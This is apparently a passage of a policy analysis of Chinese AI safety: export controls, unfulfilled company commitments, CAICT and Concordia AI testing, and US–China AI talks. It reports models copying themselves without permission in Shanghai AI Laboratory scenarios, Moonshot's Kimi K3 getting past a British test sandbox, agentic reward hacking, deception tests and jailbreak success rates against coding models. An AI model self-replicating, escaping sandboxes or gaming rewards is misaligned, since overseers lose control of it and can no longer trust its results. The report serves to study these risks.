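Other observers think the state mainly wants to keep valuable technology. China has long used the list to protect industries where it is strong, such as rare-earth processing. In 2020 it added algorithms after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold the American business. Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura told The Straits Times that the government was targeting industries where China has a growing edge. The 2026 draft also covers solar panels and gene therapy, which are unrelated to worries about rogue AI.

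Chinese leaders do not separate protecting intellectual property from protecting state security very sharply. Xi said in 2020 that protecting intellectual property affects national security. ChinaTalk nevertheless sorts the controls by their main purpose, placing those on frontier models, chips and computing clusters closer to intellectual property, and those on cyber capabilities and training data closer to state security.

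The details of the model controls support that classification. A model can fall under them because it ranks among the world's ten best for safety or training efficiency. Controlling an especially safe model does little to prevent attacks, but it makes sense if the aim is to protect good engineering. The controls also don't change Chinese users' access to a dangerous model. They would do more to stop a foreign rival from copying the model than to stop a foreign criminal from using it, because the criminal could still use it through an API. The developer could detect abuse there, however, and cut off access.

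The general controls on large models therefore seem intended mostly to prevent leakage, and the ban on attack tools mostly to improve safety. Analysts at Trivium China said on the Sinica Podcast's *Trivium China Podcast* that the government is trying to balance the competitiveness of its models, cybersecurity fears and control over the technology. The draft fits this description better than one based on any single motive.

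The October draft is also less drastic than some foreign users feared. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke argued in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing was making clear it could cut off the supply of open models, but was not yet doing so. In July, Alvin Wang Graylin was puzzled that leaders of Chinese laboratories had told him the government had not pressed them to close their models, while Reuters and the *Financial Times* were reporting plans for controls. He thought that the laboratories might not have been told, that officials might disagree with one another, or that the plans might be narrower than a general move to closed weights. The exemptions in the draft make the last explanation more likely.

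### Promises that nobody has to keep

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments that closely followed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments developers from several countries had made at the Seoul summit earlier that year. The version updated at the World AI Conference in July 2025 put slightly more emphasis on frontier risks and international cooperation, but DeepSeek was conspicuously absent, AI Frontiers reported. DeepSeek may not have rejected the commitments, since it had signed the first version, but losing China's best-known developer made the second version less convincing.

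By October 2025 none of the Chinese companies that had signed in Seoul had fulfilled those commitments, although compliance was patchy in other countries too. The central promise was to publish a safety policy for the most capable models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by an American organisation that tests AI models, compares 12 such policies. They typically set out:

- thresholds at which a model's abilities would pose a severe risk;
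- protection against theft of the model's weights;
- safeguards against misuse;
- conditions under which the company would halt a release.

Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates have published policies of this kind, so the practice is not limited to American companies.

Z.AI, which signed in Seoul under its earlier name, Zhipu, came closer to the spirit of the promise in 2026, when it reviewed the security of its GLM-5.3 model before releasing the weights. Other Chinese developers reduced the offensive abilities of individual models that autumn. These were real precautions, but they don't amount to a public statement of what results would lead a company to withhold a future model.

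Chinese developers could adopt the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025, instead of writing such a policy from scratch. A developer that adopted it would agree in advance to take more care when a model crossed one of the framework's yellow lines and to stop at a red line.

Jack Clark of Anthropic saw a convergence between the two organisations' accompanying tests and British and American work, in both the risks studied and the methods used. This is good evidence about the researchers but much weaker evidence about the rest of the industry, because no developer is obliged to use the framework.

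The industry alliance added its commitments on agents in February 2026. So far, the best evidence on whether companies that sign such commitments behave differently comes from tests of their models.

### What the testers found

CAICT assessed 15 open-source coding models in July 2025: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. The testers asked the models to write code from a description, rewrite existing code and explain code. They checked the responses for faults, such as invented functions, and tested whether the models would help with malicious software.

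The models did worst at refusing to write attack code. People without expert knowledge obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of outputs could do real harm without changes. When testers used more advanced tricks to get around the safeguards, the models refused less than 40% of the time. They resisted 53.7% of requests to rewrite code for malicious purposes. CAICT rated one model a controllable risk, three low, nine medium and two high, according to Concordia AI's summary of the full results.

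These figures show that the safeguards were weak, but working attack code does not guarantee a successful attack. Researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences tested more realistic attacks with PACEbench, a set of simulated networks where a model had to find a target among several machines, combine flaws and get past real defences. Seven frontier models could exploit some single flaws but did much worse on complex networks, and none got past defences such as a web application firewall. The researchers concluded in 2025 that the models did not yet pose a significant threat in practice.

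That conclusion is now out of date. By mid-2026, GLM-5.2 was approaching Mythos's ability to find vulnerabilities. In October 2026, the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used a DeepSeek model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries, Ding and Anderson report. CAICT was right to treat coding models as an urgent risk, even though the first realistic tests were reassuring.

CAICT has also tested reasoning models. With the financial technology company Ant Group, it found that 6% of the reasoning processes of DeepSeek's R1 model touched on sensitive categories, which it called a new type of content security risk. It also reported that harmful output from one Chinese reasoning model rose by 200% when testers tried to elicit it. ChinAI points out that CAICT has published most of its results without naming the models, so customers learn that some popular models are risky but not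 which ones, and developers face little embarrassment over poor results.

#### A broader benchmark

On 10 February 2026 CAICT released its AI Safety Benchmark 2.0. The original version covered harmful content, resistance to attacks and the safety of applications. The new one adds self-awareness, deception, loss of control, misuse in dangerous fields, and the safety of agents and of AI in sectors such as energy, finance and transport. CAICT had given loss of control a medium-to-low priority in November, but evidently still thought it worth testing for.

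The published tests cover much less than the benchmark. CAICT's first results for 2026 covered agents that run on devices. These agents rarely produced harmful content, but many could not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. The test categories announced for the first half of the year included only some of the new risks, and Concordia AI could not tell when CAICT would test the rest.

Companies that sign up can advertise their CAICT certificates, but a developer might be less keen to volunteer for a test of whether its model deceives people. CAICT could add such a test to the benchmark without any company agreeing to take it.

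Shanghai AI Laboratory has gone further in testing for loss of control. In 2025 its researchers studied whether models would copy themselves without permission. In one scenario a model faced a surge in demand, and in another it was losing computing resources. The researchers checked whether the model recognised a problem, formed an intention to copy itself, succeeded, and confirmed that the copy had served its purpose. AI Safety in China reported that more than half of 21 models showed a tendency towards uncontrolled self-replication. The scenarios gave the models a reason to replicate, so the result does not show how often they would do so in ordinary use.

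#### Concordia AI's risk indices

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform tracks over time the risks posed by models from 15 leading developers in China and abroad, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. It gives the models Risk Indices for cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. An index rises as a model gets better at dangerous tasks and falls as its safeguards improve, so a very capable model with strong safeguards can score as less risky than a less capable model with weak ones.

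The platform's first findings, published in *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, were that risks had risen sharply in all four fields over the previous year. In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving, while safety against loss of control had stagnated. This is roughly what one would expect if developers work on the dangers that regulators and customers can see. A model that explains how to make a poison will cause a scandal, but few customers will notice if it behaves differently when tested.

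The August update was much more alarming. Concordia AI found that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. It had launched the second version of the platform only weeks earlier, so a change of method could explain part of the increase. But an increase is consistent with other evidence from that summer, when models became much better at cyberattacks. It is also compatible with the better safeguards reported in May, since abilities can grow faster than safeguards improve.

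The measured risk rose despite the promises of 2024 and 2025. The platform covers both foreign and Chinese developers, so a general increase does not show that Chinese companies are unusually careless.

### What companies changed in 2026

In one of the clearest precautions, Z.AI carried out security reviews and alerted organisations to vulnerabilities in their systems before it released the weights of GLM-5.3 in August. Concordia AI called this a staged release. Warning organisations first gives them time to fix the flaws before attackers can use the model.

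Other developers released models with reduced offensive cyber abilities, as Moonshot AI did with Kimi K3.1 Pro and Tencent did with Hy4. Ding and Anderson report that recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot were also better at defence. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in November that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological abilities, would be strong enough to do actual harm.

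Developers can weaken these abilities by leaving material on cyberattacks out of the training data. Xiaojian Li, the founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, considered this a good balance between cost and effectiveness, but said that no method could eliminate the risk. The approach suits open-weight models because users can remove a model's refusals more easily than they can teach it something it never learned. But an attacker could still train the model on the missing material.

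Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights, which also makes misuse harder. This is weaker evidence of concern about safety, because withholding the weights brings customers to its own paid service. Graylin and colleagues report that in July, leaders of other laboratories had already described Alibaba's more closed approach to certain models as a business decision. They also found that Chinese laboratories increasingly depended on revenue from abroad, where a developer that releases its weights must compete with anyone who can host the model.

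Concordia AI's October briefings covered a new safety department at ByteDance and DeepSeek's efforts to reduce "agentic reward hacking", in which an agent earns a high score without doing its task. DeepSeek has a commercial reason for this work, since customers want agents that finish the job, but reward hacking also concerns researchers who study systems that pursue the wrong goal. ByteDance's department is harder to judge from outside, because it could have the power to delay a launch or could spend most of its time preparing content tests for the regulator.

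The briefings also covered funding for AI safety. Developers don't publish comparable figures on their safety spending. Such figures would be a useful measure of a company's priorities, and outsiders could compare them with the 10% share that Zhang Ya-Qin proposed in 2024.

#### Compliance or conviction?

These changes may be consistent with Graylin's finding in July that developers generally treat safety as a matter of compliance. The government had been discussing export restrictions with companies since the summer, so developers had a strong incentive to make their models look less dangerous before officials decided which ones to restrict.

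However, the timing does not suggest that the companies were simply reacting to the October draft. Z.AI reviewed GLM-5.3 two months before the ministries published the draft. By 29 October, less than two weeks after publication, Concordia AI was reporting Kimi's limits on offensive cyber use. Moonshot had probably begun work on those limits before the draft appeared, especially if they required changes to training. Its previous model had also broken out of a British test environment in the summer, which gave the company a separate reason to act.

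The people who blamed American chip restrictions for weak testing also told Graylin that the United States would make more computing power available if it really cared about safety. Their complaint has some merit, because thorough tests of an agent can require many long runs on the same chips that the company needs for training and for paying customers.

But the argument also suits companies that want more chips, and they might not use the extra capacity for safety. Some of the most useful precautions of 2026 needed comparatively little computing power. Telling an organisation about a flaw in its software takes staff time, as does writing a safety policy with clear thresholds. Chinese developers have also found the resources to run the content tests that the regulator requires.

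This suggests that incentives matter more than chips. If so, Graylin's finding is less discouraging than it sounds, because companies that treat safety as compliance would probably test for dangerous capabilities once regulators required it. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, predicts that regulators will eventually restrict the release of very capable models. It expects hackers to use open Chinese models in ways that embarrass the party, which it says will not tolerate that risk. Early in November an official at the National Development and Reform Commission said that the government was speeding up new safety standards and ethical guidelines for developers.

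### What would settle the question

A regulator's decision to block a popular model because it could help with cyberattacks or weapons would be the best evidence that regulators act, if the reason was public or at least well documented. A delay alone could just as easily result from concerns about political content. A mandatory standard would be almost as good if it set a pass mark for dangerous capabilities and applied to open-weight releases as well as public chatbots.

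The final export rules will be an earlier test of whether officials are worried mainly about misuse or about protecting technology. If misuse is the main worry, they would probably drop the top-10 ranking for safety, keep the ban on attack tools and limit who can use such tools inside China. Keeping the broad thresholds and leaving domestic access alone would strengthen the case that they want to protect technology. In the first licensing decisions, refusing a dangerous but second-rate model would suggest concern about safety, while refusing a harmless but commercially valuable one would suggest concern about leakage.

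A developer could settle part of the question by publishing its thresholds and then holding back a profitable model that had crossed one, which would go beyond compliance. If the government softens the export rules and Moonshot and Tencent still keep their limits on cyber abilities, the two companies probably had their own reasons for introducing them.

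## Is the dialogue aimed abroad or at home?

Chinese safety experts have put much of their effort into foreign contacts. They sign joint statements with Western scientists, help write an international report and belong to an association, CnAISDA, whose website was at first only in English. Some of this work has had an effect in China, mostly where industry groups and standards bodies rewrote foreign ideas for their own use. The experts have no visible part in the official talks between China and the United States, which trade officials lead.

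### Bletchley

Britain invited China to its November 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park despite considerable controversy. According to Singer and colleagues, the organisers wanted to focus on major risks from the most capable models and considered China's presence critical. China, the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, agreeing that such models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". A few weeks before the summit, China had set out its own ideas about world rules for AI in its Global AI Governance Initiative.

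The declaration was not binding, but Chinese experts could now point to a warning signed by their own government. That probably made the subject safer for officials to discuss too. The Shanghai official who opened Concordia AI's forum in July 2024 cited the declaration before he talked about testing models in the city.

The summit also led to Yoshua Bengio's International AI Safety Report. Three leading Chinese scientists helped oversee the 2025 edition, including Zeng Yi, who sat on its expert advisory panel, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a senior adviser. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI joined the writing team. Working on the report is more demanding than signing a warning, because contributors have to agree on what the evidence supports. But the report makes no policy recommendations, so Chinese officials could welcome it without changing anything.

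### What the scientists asked for

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) began near Oxford in October 2023, shortly before the summit. Bengio, Stuart Russell (a computer scientist at Berkeley), Andrew Yao and Zhang signed the first statement. Geoffrey Hinton signed the second. Xue Lan signed two of the first three.

| Meeting | Main requests |
|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Registration of models above a set level of capability; red lines that trigger a shutdown; a third of AI research spending for safety |
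| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines against AI that copies or improves itself without approval, seeks power, helps to make weapons of mass destruction, carries out serious cyberattacks or deceives its developers |
| Venice, September 2024 | International agreements on emergency preparedness; proof of safety from developers; research on how to verify claims about AI |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Safety assurances before deployment; red lines that others can verify; research on systems that are safe by design |

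Some of these requests later appeared in Chinese discussions. Nine months after the Oxford statement called for a third of AI research spending to go to safety, the law professor Ji Weidong called for the same share. In September 2024, TC260 proposed a register of powerful AI systems, which resembles the Oxford request for registration.

TC260 could also have got the idea from the US government. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump rescinded the order within hours of taking office in January 2025, but the same number appears in China's draft export controls of October 2026. Californian law also uses it, so the Chinese drafters could have taken it from there instead. Biden's order used the threshold to keep the government informed about powerful models, whereas the Chinese draft would use it to restrict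 their sale abroad.

### Unofficial talks on military AI

Fu Ying's Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua has discussed AI and national security with scholars at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, since 2019. At such meetings, former officials can try out ideas that would commit a government if a serving diplomat proposed them. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reported on one such discussion at Brookings in October 2026.

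In November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The unofficial talks may have contributed, since they were about military AI, but two nuclear powers could easily have reached that position without scholars' help.

Even if the scholars deserve some credit for the pledge, it is weak evidence about AI safety inside China. It covers armed forces, so a developer could release a model that helps people make weapons without breaking it. Fu's centre has contributed more to relations between the two states than to rules for Chinese companies.

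### Trade officials take over

The US and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. They issued no joint statement and did not meet again in that format before Biden left office.

China and the United States resumed their AI talks in New York in September 2026, during their eighth round of trade talks. Vice Premier He Lifeng and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led the discussion, according to a state television report carried by the financial news site Wallstreetcn. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry called it the first AI dialogue under the "economic and trade consultation mechanism". The earlier Geneva meeting had taken place outside that mechanism. The ministry said that follow-up work would stay inside it.

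Xi and Trump met at the White House a few days later. They agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. China described both as part of an eight-point consensus that also included tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" and claimed that Xi seemed to like it. The Chinese Foreign Ministry did not confirm or deny Trump's claim, saying only that it respected the American wording.

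The agenda is closer to the safety experts' concerns than the setting suggests. Bessent said the talks could cover autonomous agents that people cannot control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. On 10 November he said he also expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release. If they do, the Chinese side will need people who can test models, and Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT are obvious candidates to provide them.

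Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the Xinhua report quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). He had said much the same in Shanghai in July, so on this point he told Trump what he tells audiences in China. Trump was less interested in common rules. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* contrasts Xi's call for coordination with Trump's promise to oppose any "globalist regulation" of AI.

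The next day Bessent told CNBC that both presidents also wanted a human involved in every major military operation. No written statement from the meeting includes this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese readout mentions human control in general but no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. It is also unclear whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. Until China confirms the understanding, it is safer to treat it as Bessent's description of a conversation.

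The two sides set the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November. The Taiwanese news site UDN reported beforehand that they were still settling the agenda and participants, again within the trade mechanism. It is unclear whether the meeting took place that day or whether the Chinese delegation included any safety experts.

### What an incident channel would require in China

An incident channel could do more for safety inside China than any joint statement, because it depends on information that only companies have. Paul Triolo said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to require its major AI companies to report serious incidents. He also said the two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. He thought technical staff would have to run the channel, perhaps from existing safety institutions.

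TC260's emergency guidelines cover part of the first step, but they are not law and have no category for a model that resists its operators. A regulator preparing for the channel would have a practical reason to add that category and make reporting compulsory. Chinese experts could then present a domestic safety rule as necessary for China's diplomacy.

Deciding what counts as an incident is much harder. Triolo suggested that one trigger could be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computer systems in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. If an agent broke into a Chinese network but did no damage, the United States might tell China under Triolo's definition but could stay silent under Chan's.

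Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, said that if an American AI agent got into sensitive Chinese infrastructure, Washington would have to convince Beijing that nobody had ordered an attack. A call would be far more convincing before the Chinese discovered the agent than afterwards, which favours the lower threshold for giving notice.

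Open-weight models cause a further problem, because a developer may not know what copies of its model do on other people's computers. In August, British testers at the AI Security Institute saw Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 get past a sandbox. A Chinese duty to report would apply to Moonshot, but the company may not learn of such incidents. A channel between two governments would therefore miss some incidents involving Chinese models unless other countries also passed on what they saw.

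None of this had visibly begun by mid-November. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that Bessent did not say in his 10 November speech whether the channel was working. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most that US–China relations allow.

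### Has WAICO displaced CnAISDA?

WAICO, with 29 founding signatories and its headquarters in Shanghai, is the part of China's AI diplomacy most clearly aimed at developing countries. Foreign specialists who wanted to compare test methods with Chinese colleagues still went to CnAISDA, despite Geopolitechs's prediction that WAICO would replace it. British and American delegates attended CnAISDA's closed workshop on frontier safety two days after WAICO's founding.

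This is unsurprising, because the two bodies do different things. WAICO's members are governments, and a country must join to participate fully. CnAISDA is a network of research institutions, so a foreign official can attend its workshop without endorsing a Chinese-led organisation. The two overlap mainly on help for developing countries, the last of the six proposals CnAISDA made at its launch in Paris.

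The prediction about CnAISDA's prominence was partly right. CnAISDA had an official plenary at the 2025 conference but only a closed evening event in 2026, the same week the government launched WAICO. If Chinese leaders mainly want followers abroad, WAICO, which has 29 member states, serves them better than CnAISDA's eight research institutions do.

The trade talks may be a bigger threat to CnAISDA's role than WAICO. CnAISDA's founders presented it as China's representative to foreign safety institutes, and the Carnegie researchers expected it to look for ways to work with the United States. When Washington finally agreed to talk about testing and loss of control, He Lifeng led the Chinese side. CnAISDA's members may advise him or could later staff the incident channel, but no public account of the talks mentions them.

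Cooperation with other countries has also stayed modest. Singer and colleagues report that Britain's institute had approached Chinese organisations and that Singapore had worked with BAAI on red-teaming. They thought foreign institutes might be reluctant to go as far as joint testing, which is politically sensitive. A joint test requires each side to show the other how it looks for dangerous abilities, and the same methods can help someone who wants to find and use those abilities.

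### Foreign ideas in Chinese versions

CnAISDA's English-only website suggests that the association is aimed abroad, since it would have published in Chinese if it wanted to advise Chinese developers. But the website is weak evidence about the wider dialogue, because the association's members publish a great deal in Chinese under their own names.

The company safety commitments are the best example of an idea from abroad being adopted in China. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and two more, 01.AI and MiniMax, signed on the sidelines of the Paris summit in February 2025. Far more companies accepted the idea once it came from a Chinese body. Between the two summits, 17 signed the version from the industry alliance, which works under the guidance of the industry ministry.

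The Carnegie researchers draw from this the general lesson that ideas about safety can spread without a treaty when they suit a country's own interests, and that such borrowing may last longer than rigid international agreements. The adoption of the commitments supports the first claim, but the second is much less certain because the companies have done little to carry the commitments out.

Timing is also evidence. CnAISDA debuted at the same Paris summit where Vice President JD Vance said that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". The United States, China's most important foreign partner, was losing interest in AI safety just as China joined the international discussion. Chinese institutions kept working on it anyway. TC260 gave loss of control more space that September and set up its AI safety working group the next spring, before American interest in official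 talks revived later that year.

Some of the dialogue also takes place where few foreigners would notice it. After the Third Plenum in 2024, a senior official in Jiangsu province wrote about the party's new safety goal in the party's newspaper, *People's Daily*, and called for research on "frontier safety technology" and on keeping general-purpose large models safe and controllable. A provincial official gains nothing abroad by writing this there. He may have been repeating a line from the central leadership, but in that case the leadership wanted party members to hear it.

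Other documents could support a more cynical view, that the warnings about catastrophe are meant for foreign readers. TC260's Framework, which has an official English version, contains the committee's most dramatic passages, on AI that seeks power or improves itself. The guidance for Chinese engineers, such as the emergency guidelines and the working group's first list of priorities, is tamer.

A more ordinary explanation is that statements of principle in any country cover more than technical standards do, because a standard has to describe something that engineers can already measure. CAICT's second benchmark added deception and loss of control in February 2026, which suggests that the gap between the two can close. The cynical explanation will become more plausible if the new categories stay unused while the Framework's warnings grow with every edition.

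### What a foreign reputation is worth in Beijing

Foreign ties have helped Chinese experts get the attention of officials at home. In July 2025, for example, Yao and Hinton met Shanghai's party secretary. Yao is eminent enough to get such a meeting alone, but a visit by a famous foreigner gives a busy politician a reason to spend an hour on AI safety. The founding of CnAISDA is a larger example. Experts who wanted a safety institute anyway could tell the bureaucracy that China would be left out without one.

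Concordia AI's seat in TC260's working group is a more lasting gain. Its part in the International AI Safety Report may have helped it get the seat, and so may its research with Shanghai AI Laboratory, which was closer to what a standards committee needs.

The opposite argument is that success abroad replaces work at home. A workshop for foreign delegations costs the government little, whereas a compulsory test for dangerous abilities could delay the models on which its growth plans depend. If the workshop satisfies foreigners, as MIRI's trusting memo of July 2026 shows it easily can, officials have less reason to require the test.

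CnAISDA fits that argument well, since it has hosted foreign guests while other bodies received the new testing work. A few senior people, including Xue and Zeng, also do much of the foreign work, and their time at summits takes them away from the committees that write Chinese rules.

But the argument assumes that these experts would have achieved more if they had worked only within China, and the record before Bletchley offers little support for that. When Xue's committee wrote its ethical norms in 2021, the experts had fewer foreign engagements and no more power over regulators. Their reputation abroad has probably helped them to be heard and to get a few seats on committees. It has not given them any authority over developers, which in China has to come from a ministry or the Cyberspace Administration.

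### After the trade truce

Because the AI dialogue is part of the trade talks, a tariff dispute could stop it. In November China suspended its additional 24% tariff on American goods for only two more months, which extends the truce to about 10 January 2027. Trump and Xi may meet once more before then, at the G20 summit in Florida in December, according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026).

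If the truce collapsed and the AI dialogue ended with it, Chinese regulators would have no American partner to impress. If they then made it compulsory to report AI incidents, including models escaping their operators' control, that would be strong evidence that their concern is domestic. If they instead stopped working on reporting when the talks ended, that would suggest China had wanted the dialogue mainly for its diplomatic value.

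If the talks continue, the list of delegates will help show whether the dialogue is aimed abroad or at home. A Chinese team of trade officials and diplomats could agree on very little about testing. Including evaluators from Shanghai AI Laboratory or CAICT would be more promising, especially if the same people later wrote the reporting rules for Chinese companies. CnAISDA could also provide evidence of a domestic aim by publishing test methods in Chinese and persuading a developer such as DeepSeek or Moonshot to use them before a release.
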